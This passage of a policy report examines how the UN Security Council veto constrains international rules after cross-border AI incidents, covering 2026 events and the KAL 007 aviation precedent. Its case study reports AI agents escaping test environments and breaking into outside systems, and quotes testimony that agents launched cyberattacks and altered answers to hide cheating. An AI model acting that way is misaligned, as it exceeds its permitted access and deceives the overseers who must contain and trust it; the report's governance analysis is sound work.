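# Making international rules after an AI incident when a permanent member can veto the UN Security Council

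## What a Security Council veto stops and what it leaves open

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen member states. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can impose legal duties on all UN members, but any permanent member can veto a draft resolution by voting against it.

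The veto matters for artificial intelligence because the leading developers have their headquarters in two of the five permanent members, the United States and China. If an AI system built in one of them did serious harm in other countries, the government with the most control over the developer and the evidence could also keep the Council from acting. Other states would then have to respond outside the Council, as they have after airliners were shot down and chemical weapons were used.

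### How a Council decision binds

In this report, a rule is binding if it creates a legal duty for a state. A recommendation or political pledge may influence a government, but ignoring it breaks no law. The Council's power to bind states comes from a treaty, the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", and under Article 103, their Charter duties prevail over those under any other treaty. For example, a government cannot use a trade agreement to justify ignoring a Council embargo.

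Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, allows the Security Council to investigate a dispute, call on the parties to settle it and recommend terms. Chapter VII gives the Council stronger powers, but it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may call for provisional measures while it considers what to do (Article 40). It may then order measures short of force, which include cutting economic relations, transport and communications (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it may use armed force (Article 42).

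Article 39 does not list what can threaten the peace and leaves the Council to decide, so the Council could legally treat a cross-border AI failure as such a threat. The source state (the state from whose territory, companies or forces the harm came) could not avoid enforcement measures by arguing that its AI industry is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) generally protects domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council therefore has wide enough legal powers to act, but getting the votes is difficult.

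### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council's procedural decisions need the votes of any nine of its fifteen members. All other decisions need nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A non-procedural draft with fourteen votes in favour therefore fails if a permanent member casts the one vote against it.

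A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, and the resolution can still pass with nine votes in favour. Read literally, the word "concurring" in Article 27 suggests that all five must vote yes, but the Council has never applied it that strictly. An official United Nations study of the article, from when the Council still had eleven members, already has an annex of cases in which permanent members chose to abstain. A permanent member can therefore abstain to let through a text that it dislikes but does not want to be seen blocking. After an AI incident, an abstention might be the most that other governments could hope for from the source state.

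The five permanent members have the veto because they refused to create the UN without it. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the League's Council could block action. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the major powers proposed keeping this power for themselves alone, and smaller states fought the proposal. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, recounts how the American senator Tom Connally told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, then tore up his own copy. The sponsoring governments argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act in so serious a matter as a result of a decision "in which they had not concurred".

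By the same study's count, permanent members used the veto 320 times between the UN's founding and the end of 2025, on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of these, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings in 1953 and 1996, and the official communiqués did not name the state that cast them. France and the United Kingdom last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a draft that condemned the American invasion of Panama. The voting rule for such drafts did not prevent the United States from blocking criticism of its own conduct. China cast fifteen of its vetoes after 2006, all of them together with Russia. Vetoes have recently become more frequent, and the seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986.

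The veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Charter's section headed "Procedure" covers matters such as where the Council meets, its own rules, and inviting states that are not Council members. Nine votes are also enough to send a deadlocked matter to the General Assembly, as happened over Ukraine in February 2022. A permanent member would therefore find it hard to prevent any discussion of an AI incident. The veto does cover an investigation under Article 34, because that article is part of Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and the veto extends to that chapter as well as to coercion.

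### The duty to abstain

The drafters made one attempt to keep states from judging their own cases. The last clause of Article 27(3) requires any Council member that is party to a dispute, whether permanent or elected, to abstain when the Council votes on a decision under Chapter VI or on encouraging settlement through regional bodies. The aim is that no member should be "party, judge and jury at the same time", a phrase that Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) quotes from a Council meeting.

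The abstention clause would be of limited use after an AI incident because it does not apply to Chapter VII. The source state might have to abstain while the Council recommended an inquiry, but it could still veto sanctions or any other binding measure. States could also argue about who is a "party to a dispute". Article 34 covers both disputes and "situations", but the duty to abstain applies only to disputes. A government whose private company built the system could well claim that the dispute is between the company and its victims.

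In practice, states have often failed to comply with the clause. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, only three of them by a permanent member, the United Kingdom. The legal scholar Enrico Milano identified sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina cited the clause in 1960 when it declined to vote on its complaint that Israel had seized the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory, but such recusals have been extremely rare since. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) discusses a March 2014 draft resolution that would have denied any validity to the referendum planned in Crimea. The duty to abstain depends on there being a dispute, and the draft urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" through direct dialogue, but Russia still vetoed it. It would be unwise to base a plan for AI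 incidents on this clause.

### Drafts that never reach a vote

Counts of vetoes understate the veto's effect. *UN Security Council Working Methods* (Security Council Report, 2024) describes how sponsors quite often do not table a draft because a permanent member has threatened to veto it. These cases are hard to document because a paper trail exists only if the sponsors circulate the text as a Council document, which they mostly do when they expect it to pass. Once a draft is "in blue", the Council's term for a text ready for a vote, the vote usually follows within 24 hours (UN Geneva, 2024). Council members bargain over drafts, and sponsors abandon them, before this stage and in private.

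The effect of an expected veto is occasionally visible from outside. In 1999 NATO states intervened in Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because they expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one. Sponsors sometimes force a vote even when they know they will lose, to put on record who supported a measure and who blocked it. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a handbook on the Council's practice, describes a 2019 meeting on Venezuela at which the Russian representative accused the United States of tabling a hopeless text in order to "point a finger". After an AI incident, the absence of a veto would be weak evidence that the Council was free to act, because the expectation of one from the source state might be enough to prevent a vote.

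When a draft resolution fails, the legal result is no decision. A veto does not make the conduct lawful or forbid other states to respond. It also gives them no new powers. Under the United Nations Charter, they still may not use force except in self-defence against an armed attack (Articles 2(4) and 51), and regional organisations still may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation (Article 53).

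### What an AI incident is, and what a response can do

The most widely discussed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

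- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Harm from deliberate misuse or from several AI agents interacting counts as an "AI incident". A near miss, an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, is an "AI hazard".

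This definition is too broad for the present purpose, since a copyright infringement would qualify. The paper also defines a narrower class, the serious AI incident, which involves death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave harm of the other kinds. An AI disaster is more severe still, disrupting a whole community or society and possibly exceeding its capacity to cope. For a serious incident, disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", so a week-long power failure that engineers fully repaired might qualify only through the deaths or damage it caused. The paper presents all of these definitions as drafts and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. None of them requires the harm to cross a border. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, lists inconsistent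 and unclear definitions first among its findings. The problem of the veto arises with serious incidents that affect more than one state, and "AI incident" from here on means one of those.

Suppose an AI agent built by a company in a permanent member's territory shuts down hospital systems in three other countries. Governments might want four things in response, and a veto would obstruct some of these more than others.

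The affected states will want to establish which system acted, on whose instructions, and what its developer knew. They can examine their own hospitals' networks without anyone's permission, but the developer's records are in the source state. A common reporting format would help. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes one with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory within the framework. Countries may adopt it as a benchmark, but it does not oblige any state to report.

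Assigning responsibility requires legal judgment as well as facts. It includes attribution, which covers both who caused the incident and whether the law treats the act as a state's own. A private company's conduct is ordinarily not attributed to its government, but the government may have breached its own duty, for instance by failing to prevent harm it knew about.

A new rule would govern future conduct, and might oblige states to report such failures within hours or to test systems before release. A veto is the greatest obstacle to imposing penalties, whether sanctions, compensation or the loss of market access, because only the Council can order every state to take part. Willing states can still restrict their own trade within the limits of the treaties they have signed.

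### How a state becomes bound without the Council

The third aim, a new rule, is the hardest to achieve without the source state, because nearly every way of making international law requires some form of acceptance by the state concerned.

States ordinarily give formal consent to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. They usually sign first, but a signature alone is usually not enough to bind them. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its text specifies, and it creates no duties for a state that stays out. Negotiators can make entry into force harder by requiring particular states to ratify. Under Article 110, the United Nations Charter could take effect only after all five future permanent members had ratified it. A similar clause in an AI treaty naming the United States and China would give each of them a veto over the treaty's entry into force, in addition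 to its veto in the Security Council.

Governments may prefer to amend an existing treaty. In most treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The UN Charter is an exception. Under Article 108, an amendment binds every member once two thirds of them have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The amendment that enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen passed the General Assembly in December 1963 and took effect in August 1965. It bound any state that opposed it, because each state had accepted this procedure when it joined. Article 108 also prevents other states from abolishing the veto without the consent of all five permanent members.

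States can also consent by staying silent. Under some treaties, a technical rule takes effect for every party that does not object before a deadline. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, applies only to states that agreed to it in advance.

Courts bind states differently, since they mostly apply existing law. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, and agrees under Article 94 of the UN Charter to comply with the Court's decisions in its own cases. But a state can be sued there only if it has accepted the Court's jurisdiction through a general declaration, a treaty clause or an agreement for the particular case. If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, where the loser may have a veto. The General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the consent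 of the state concerned, but the opinion is not binding.

Customary international law comes closest to binding states without their consent. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The rule usually binds states that said nothing while it was forming, though a state that objected openly and persistently can usually stay exempt. Custom tends to need years of practice, and a government that expected an AI rule to burden its own companies would have good reason to object early.

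A state is seldom bound by a new rule without some form of consent, given either at the time or in advance. This is true even of Security Council decisions, which bind members that opposed them because those members agreed in advance, through Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry them out. The five permanent members agreed to this too, but kept the right to veto new decisions. Outside the Council, every state has roughly the same right to refuse a new rule for itself. If the source state refuses, the others can still bind themselves, and they can use their domestic law to regulate foreign AI companies that want to sell in their markets.

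## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the Security Council's response

In 2026, AI agents built by American companies repeatedly entered outside computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on computers with little human intervention. In several cases the companies were testing the agents in environments they had meant to isolate. The known damage was far smaller than in the example of the three countries' hospitals, but the incidents raised some of the same difficulties. The developers were in a permanent member's territory and held much of the evidence, and one of the systems the agents entered belonged to a foreign government.

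### Who discovered the break-ins

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from their test environments during an internal evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its own reconstruction of the incident, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

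According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring developers to report incidents they know about would have had no effect on OpenAI during those four days. To work sooner, the rule would also have had to require OpenAI to monitor its agents closely enough to notice the attack.

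OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. It disclosed the first three on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the evaluations dated back to April, so the public may have learned of some of these events months after they happened.

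At least one agent reached a foreign government's system. The Brazilian news magazine Veja reports in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that OpenAI's agents invaded an Australian government portal and several US government pages, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. "Invaded" may be too strong for the US pages, since the Associated Press wrote in September only that the agents had probed them.

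The Australian case comes closest to raising the veto problem, because a system built by OpenAI, a US company, entered an Australian government system, and the United States is a permanent member of the Security Council. If Australia had asked the Council to order the United States to hand over OpenAI's records, the United States could have vetoed the draft resolution. An intrusion with no known casualties was unlikely to lead to such a draft. None of these incidents appears to have caused deaths or irreversible damage to infrastructure, so they probably fall below the OECD's draft threshold for a serious incident.

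In these cases the companies acknowledged that their agents were involved. A cyberattack in late November on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which administers welfare payments, is harder to attribute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that AI tools had enabled the attack, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. The government took some services offline, and investigators had not established who was responsible. Burnham inferred that AI was used from the attack's speed and nature, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That inference does not identify the model, the attacker or the source state, so Britain has no particular government to hold to account until investigators identify one.

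### The Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security. It was the first Council meeting to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, which Stanciuc cites. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the two companies whose agents had entered outside systems, spoke at the meeting, as did Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

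Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, opened the briefing. He told ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger as marketing, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He called for governments to license the most advanced systems. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying their own choices had created that situation.

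Altman and Amodei asked for international controls on the technology their companies sell. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both men said that countries, acting through the Council, had to set safeguards, and that no single company or country should hold all of AI's power. Amodei also asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Such standards could take many legal forms, from a binding Council resolution to a voluntary agreement among companies.

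### What the five permanent members want

The United States opposed new international machinery at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". President Donald Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. Their position conflicted with the advice the Council received from the heads of two leading American AI companies. Only the government can vote in the Council, but the companies could still share evidence voluntarily after an incident, as OpenAI did when it published its technical report.

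France wants rules made at the UN. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said the international community "must now regulate" AI. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, written for China's state news agency Xinhua, that he also urged states to write rules together within the UN framework and set up a global mechanism for AI governance. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, also supported international standards but intended to pursue them through the G20, a forum of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He told the Council that the companies' chiefs were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them.

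China supports a role for the UN but has not offered to put its own companies under international supervision. In September its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. He went further in a Council debate on 24 November, arguing that the UN should be "the main channel for global technology governance", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), adds that he called for broadly agreed frameworks and standards and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

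Fu also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and build technological barriers, probably a reference to American limits on chip exports. He opposed using a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. China could use the sovereignty argument against foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories, so its support for UN governance is compatible with vetoing measures aimed at China.

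Russia was more openly reluctant in September. Its deputy ambassador said that minimising the risks of AI meant first of all ensuring human control, but that each state should choose its own controls. 尚 and 谭 report that he wanted international talks to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a text by objecting, so Russia would keep its power to block in any new forum, and every other member would have the same power. Purely intergovernmental talks could also leave out the developers, who know most about how their systems behave.

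Of the five permanent members, France and Britain favour common international rules, while the United States rejects any new structure to make them. China and Russia accept international discussion on terms that would protect their freedom to refuse. These positions concern general governance, and a government might vote differently after a disaster, especially if its own citizens were among the victims. But the incidents of 2026 involved American companies, and the United States has given the clearest sign that it would resist a binding rule.

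### Earlier meetings and the November debate

The Council had discussed AI several times before September 2026. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* notes that Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, chaired the second. Council members also held informal "Arria-formula" meetings, including one in December 2023 at which Albania and the United Arab Emirates raised AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation.

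South Korea organised a larger debate on 24 September 2025, chaired by its president, Lee Jae Myung. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio as a briefer for that meeting too. Members worried about military misuse and digital inequality, and saw a need for global rules. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that they disagreed about whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. The same disagreement divided the permanent members a year later, after the agent incidents. By then Bengio could describe to the Council cyberattacks that agents had carried out, whereas speakers in September 2025 had warned of cyberattacks as a risk.

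The debate of 24 November 2026 moved from the safety of AI systems to conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, a theme chosen by Latvia, which held the presidency that month. Speakers discussed AI in targeting, drones, disinformation and peacekeeping. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) describes broad agreement that diplomacy must stay central and that humans must oversee the technology. According to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the UN Charter and existing international law remain as relevant as ever, and that no AI system can replace people in building trust between the parties to a conflict.

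UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight and accountability for AI companies. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. The Secretary-General has no power to impose such a framework on states.

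The Council has made one small change to its working arrangements. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could help provide the structured access to technical expertise on AI that the Council lacks, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. The same study finds that the Council's existing mechanisms struggle to attribute responsibility for harm involving AI, and argues that members have done little to work out when such harm amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39. It recommends adapting existing tools, for example through regular briefings, because a formal subsidiary body on AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists.

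No state appears to have put a draft resolution on AI safety to a vote in the Council. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes repeated debates, statements and, on 2 September 2026, an informal dialogue about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. Press reports of the September and November meetings mention neither a draft nor a vote. On this evidence, no permanent member has vetoed action on AI safety. A government may have considered a draft and dropped it because it expected American opposition, but there is no public sign of this.

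Council debates that produce no resolution may still have some legal effect. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that when states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the General Assembly and elsewhere, they contribute to customary international law. This is plausible for human control of weapons, which several governments endorse in similar words. It is much less plausible for a duty to report AI incidents or to test systems before release, because speeches in favour of such duties do not amount to a general practice. The United States has also publicly opposed global regulation, and it could cite those statements if it later claimed to be exempt from such a rule as a persistent objector.

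### The channel between the United States and China

While the Council debated, the United States and China negotiated with each other. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and China had not said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving out chip controls separated a shared safety problem from one of the most contentious issues between the two countries.

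Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the channel at their summit in Washington a few days later. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a White House fact sheet released on the night of 25 September announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.

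Bessent described the arrangement in more detail on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. If an agent from one country attacked systems in the other, a warning could keep the victim's government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliating.

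Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Bessent's words, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This account comes from the American side. Xinhua attributed a more general statement to Xi, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

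The Shenzhen summit did not bring the two governments closer on global rules. Veja reports that Trump, in his speech there, opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and said the United States would not allow it. He also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling. His position is consistent with a bilateral alert channel, which lets the American government manage particular dangers without accepting rules written by others.

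The channel still lacks most of the rules it would need to work. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give. Before the September summit, Bessent had spoken of incidents that could affect national security, which suggests a threshold but does not define one. An agent that entered a hospital network in the other country might qualify, but a model that helped criminals steal money might not. If each government decides for itself, it can treat an embarrassing incident as too minor to report.

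The contact points and deadlines are also undefined. According to Bessent, either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. "Prompt" could mean an hour or a week, and it is unclear when that period would begin. In the Hugging Face case, it could have begun with the intrusion, with Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, or with OpenAI's finding four days later. If it began only once the source state's government had confirmed the facts, the warning could come too late to limit the damage.

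On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja reported that the two governments were expected to settle the details within days. No details appeared to be public by early December. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reported that China's foreign ministry had announced that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but gave no details or timetable. The meeting coincided with a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

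Even with these details settled, a government that stayed silent would probably break no new legal duty, because the channel appears to rest on a political understanding and not a treaty. The channel also gives other countries no rights. If an American agent intruded into an Australian government portal, the channel would not require the United States or China to tell Australia. It also would not require them to tell the hospitals' governments in the earlier example, even though that agent came from one of the two countries with a channel.

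### The G20 and Britain's plans for 2027

The G20 includes 19 large economies, among them all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as the European Union and the African Union. None of the five has a formal veto there, but the group works by consensus. It could produce a common political standard, but its leaders' declarations are not legally binding, so governments would still have to put the standard into domestic law or a treaty.

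The United States chairs the G20 in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that a White House official said the government would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The American agenda cuts the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and treats AI mainly as a source of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

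Britain takes over the presidency after Miami and wants to make AI safety its main subject. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", for leaders to agree at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government's announcement, sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
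- developers are open about the risks that they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second guardrail deals most directly with the incidents of 2026. The announcement sets no reporting deadline. It covers informing governments and the public but does not specify whether a foreign government whose systems were affected would be told first. Some of this may become clearer when the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, publishes its proposed international standards, which are due before the Miami summit. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that cannot examine an advanced model themselves.

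EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the compact is so far only a proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says Burnham will need approval from both the United States and China. It says he is unlikely to make a major move in Miami and more likely to begin private talks there, aimed at an agreement a year later. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

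That phrase leaves open what Britain would do if the United States refused to join. A compact without the United States would not oblige the American government to report the next incident or share an American company's records. To include the United States, Britain might have to accept weaker wording, perhaps a general promise of transparency with no deadline and no outside check. Officials will probably have to choose between wide membership and demanding terms well before the Manchester summit, because they will have to decide whom to consult on the first draft.

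## Korean Air Lines Flight 007: a vetoed resolution and an amended aviation treaty

In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner and then vetoed the Security Council's response. A little over eight months later, governments agreed through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft, and the Soviet delegation voted for the ban. ICAO is a specialised agency, a treaty-based body linked to the UN with its own members and voting rules. The Soviet Union already belonged to ICAO and had no veto there. Governments have no comparable organisation for AI.

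### From the shooting to the veto

Flight 007 was a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul. After a stop in Anchorage, Alaska, it drifted north of its route and crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula and the island of Sakhalin, both Soviet territory. On 1 September a Soviet fighter hit it with at least one missile, and the plane fell into the sea. All 269 people on board died.

The Soviet account changed over the following week. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a top-secret file from Moscow, reproduces the official statements. The state news agency, TASS, first reported that an unidentified aircraft had ignored Soviet fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September the government admitted that a fighter had carried out an order to "halt the flight". It said the pilots could not have known the aircraft was civilian and accused the United States of using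 the airliner to spy.

The draft resolution that the Soviet Union vetoed on 12 September was mild and imposed no penalty. Seventeen states sponsored the UN Security Council's *Revised draft resolution* (1983), under which the Council would have deplored the destruction of the airliner, declared such use of force incompatible with the norms of international behaviour, and asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate and report within 14 days.

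Even so, the draft resolution received only nine votes, the minimum for adoption. The record of the UN Security Council's *2476th Meeting* (1983) shows that Poland and the Soviet Union voted against it and that China, Guyana, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe abstained. If one supporter had abstained, the draft would have failed even without the Soviet veto. Guyana objected that the text prejudged the investigation it called for. Malta voted in favour only after the sponsors assured it that they would pursue better protection for airliners at ICAO.

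On 2 September, ten days before the veto, South Korea had already asked for an emergency meeting of ICAO's governing council, which the vetoed draft welcomed. France also told the Security Council that it would propose an amendment to the main aviation treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. It could start from a similar ban it had proposed in 1973, after Israel shot down a Libyan airliner, which had fallen short of the required two-thirds majority.

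### No permanent seats at ICAO

The Chicago Convention created ICAO with two main political bodies, the Assembly and the Council. Every member state sits in the Assembly and has one vote. The Assembly elects the Council, which had 33 members in 1983, for three-year terms. The election rules favour states with large air transport industries, so the Soviet Union and the United States could usually count on seats, but each had only one vote, the same as smaller members such as Jamaica. In autumn 1983 New Zealand argued that the Assembly should not re-elect the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union kept its seat.

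The ICAO Council met in Montreal on 15 and 16 September. *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders* (Augustin, 1998) traces the debate through the official minutes. The ICAO Council voted 26 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to direct ICAO's Secretary General to investigate. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia voted against, and Algeria, China and India abstained. Four days after the veto, governments had thus ordered an inquiry much like the one the Soviet Union had blocked in the Security Council. The ICAO Council also accepted France's proposal for an extraordinary session of the Assembly to consider the amendment.

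At the same meeting, the United States lost a vote on a second resolution, proposed by France, that set detailed tasks for the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's body of technical experts. The voting lists in *Documents Concerning the Korean Air Lines Incident* (1983) show that the United States, Australia, Jamaica and the Netherlands opposed it, but it passed by six votes to four with 17 abstentions. Little was at stake, since the dispute was mainly about how closely to direct the experts. Still, two permanent members of the Security Council voted against ICAO resolutions that day and could not block them.

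ICAO did not punish the Soviet Union, but governments and private groups imposed their own penalties. Japan suspended flights to and from the Soviet Union, and the United States refused to renew a transport agreement. Pilots' associations in twelve countries joined a three-week ban on flying to Moscow. Nine governments prepared diplomatic notes to the Soviet Union about compensation, but it refused to pay.

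### An inquiry without the flight recorders

The ICAO Council had the power to order an inquiry but could not make the Soviet Union take part. Canada and France relied on Article 55(e) of the Chicago Convention, which allows the Council to investigate obstacles to international air navigation at a member's request. The Soviet government replied that its law did not permit foreign investigators on its territory. It cited Article 26, which has the state where an accident happens conduct the inquiry, and said that its own commission was already investigating.

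South Korea, Japan and the United States helped the ICAO team, but the Soviet Union supplied only a preliminary report from its own investigation. The team therefore lacked the cockpit voice recorder, the flight data recorder and any record of what Soviet ground controllers had said to the fighter pilots. In its December 1983 report, the team rejected the spying theory and offered two likely explanations for the wrong course. The crew might have left the autopilot on a constant compass heading, or might have entered the aircraft's starting position with a ten-degree error in longitude. The team also concluded that the Soviet authorities had assumed they were tracking an intelligence aircraft and had not made exhaustive efforts to check. The Air Navigation Commission reviewed the report and could not fully endorse either explanation.

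At Nigeria's suggestion, the ICAO Council postponed a detailed discussion and again asked all parties for any information they had, but it received nothing new. On 6 March 1984 it approved an American draft that condemned the use of force and deplored the Soviet refusal to cooperate. *KAL 007* (Rabe, 1984) reports a secret vote of 20 to 2, with 9 abstentions. Support had fallen by six votes since September. The secret ballot makes it impossible to know which governments changed their votes or why, but several had said in the debate that they wanted to wait for more evidence.

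The Soviet Union withheld evidence, which delayed an agreed account of the facts but did not prevent the condemnation. Similarly, if a government refused to release an AI developer's logs, other states could still criticise it, but they might not know what had gone wrong.

### What Article 3 bis requires

The extraordinary Assembly opened on 24 April 1984 and lasted just under three weeks. On 10 May the 107 states present unanimously adopted a new article, numbered 3 bis because it follows Article 3. According to The Press' *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* (1984), a newspaper report from Montreal, the Soviet delegation joined in the applause. Delegates said little about Flight 007 itself during the session.

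Article 3 bis has four parts:

- States must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight" and must not endanger the people on board when they intercept an aircraft. This does not change their rights and duties under the UN Charter.
- A state may order a civil aircraft to land if it enters the state's airspace without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that someone is using it for purposes contrary to the Chicago Convention.
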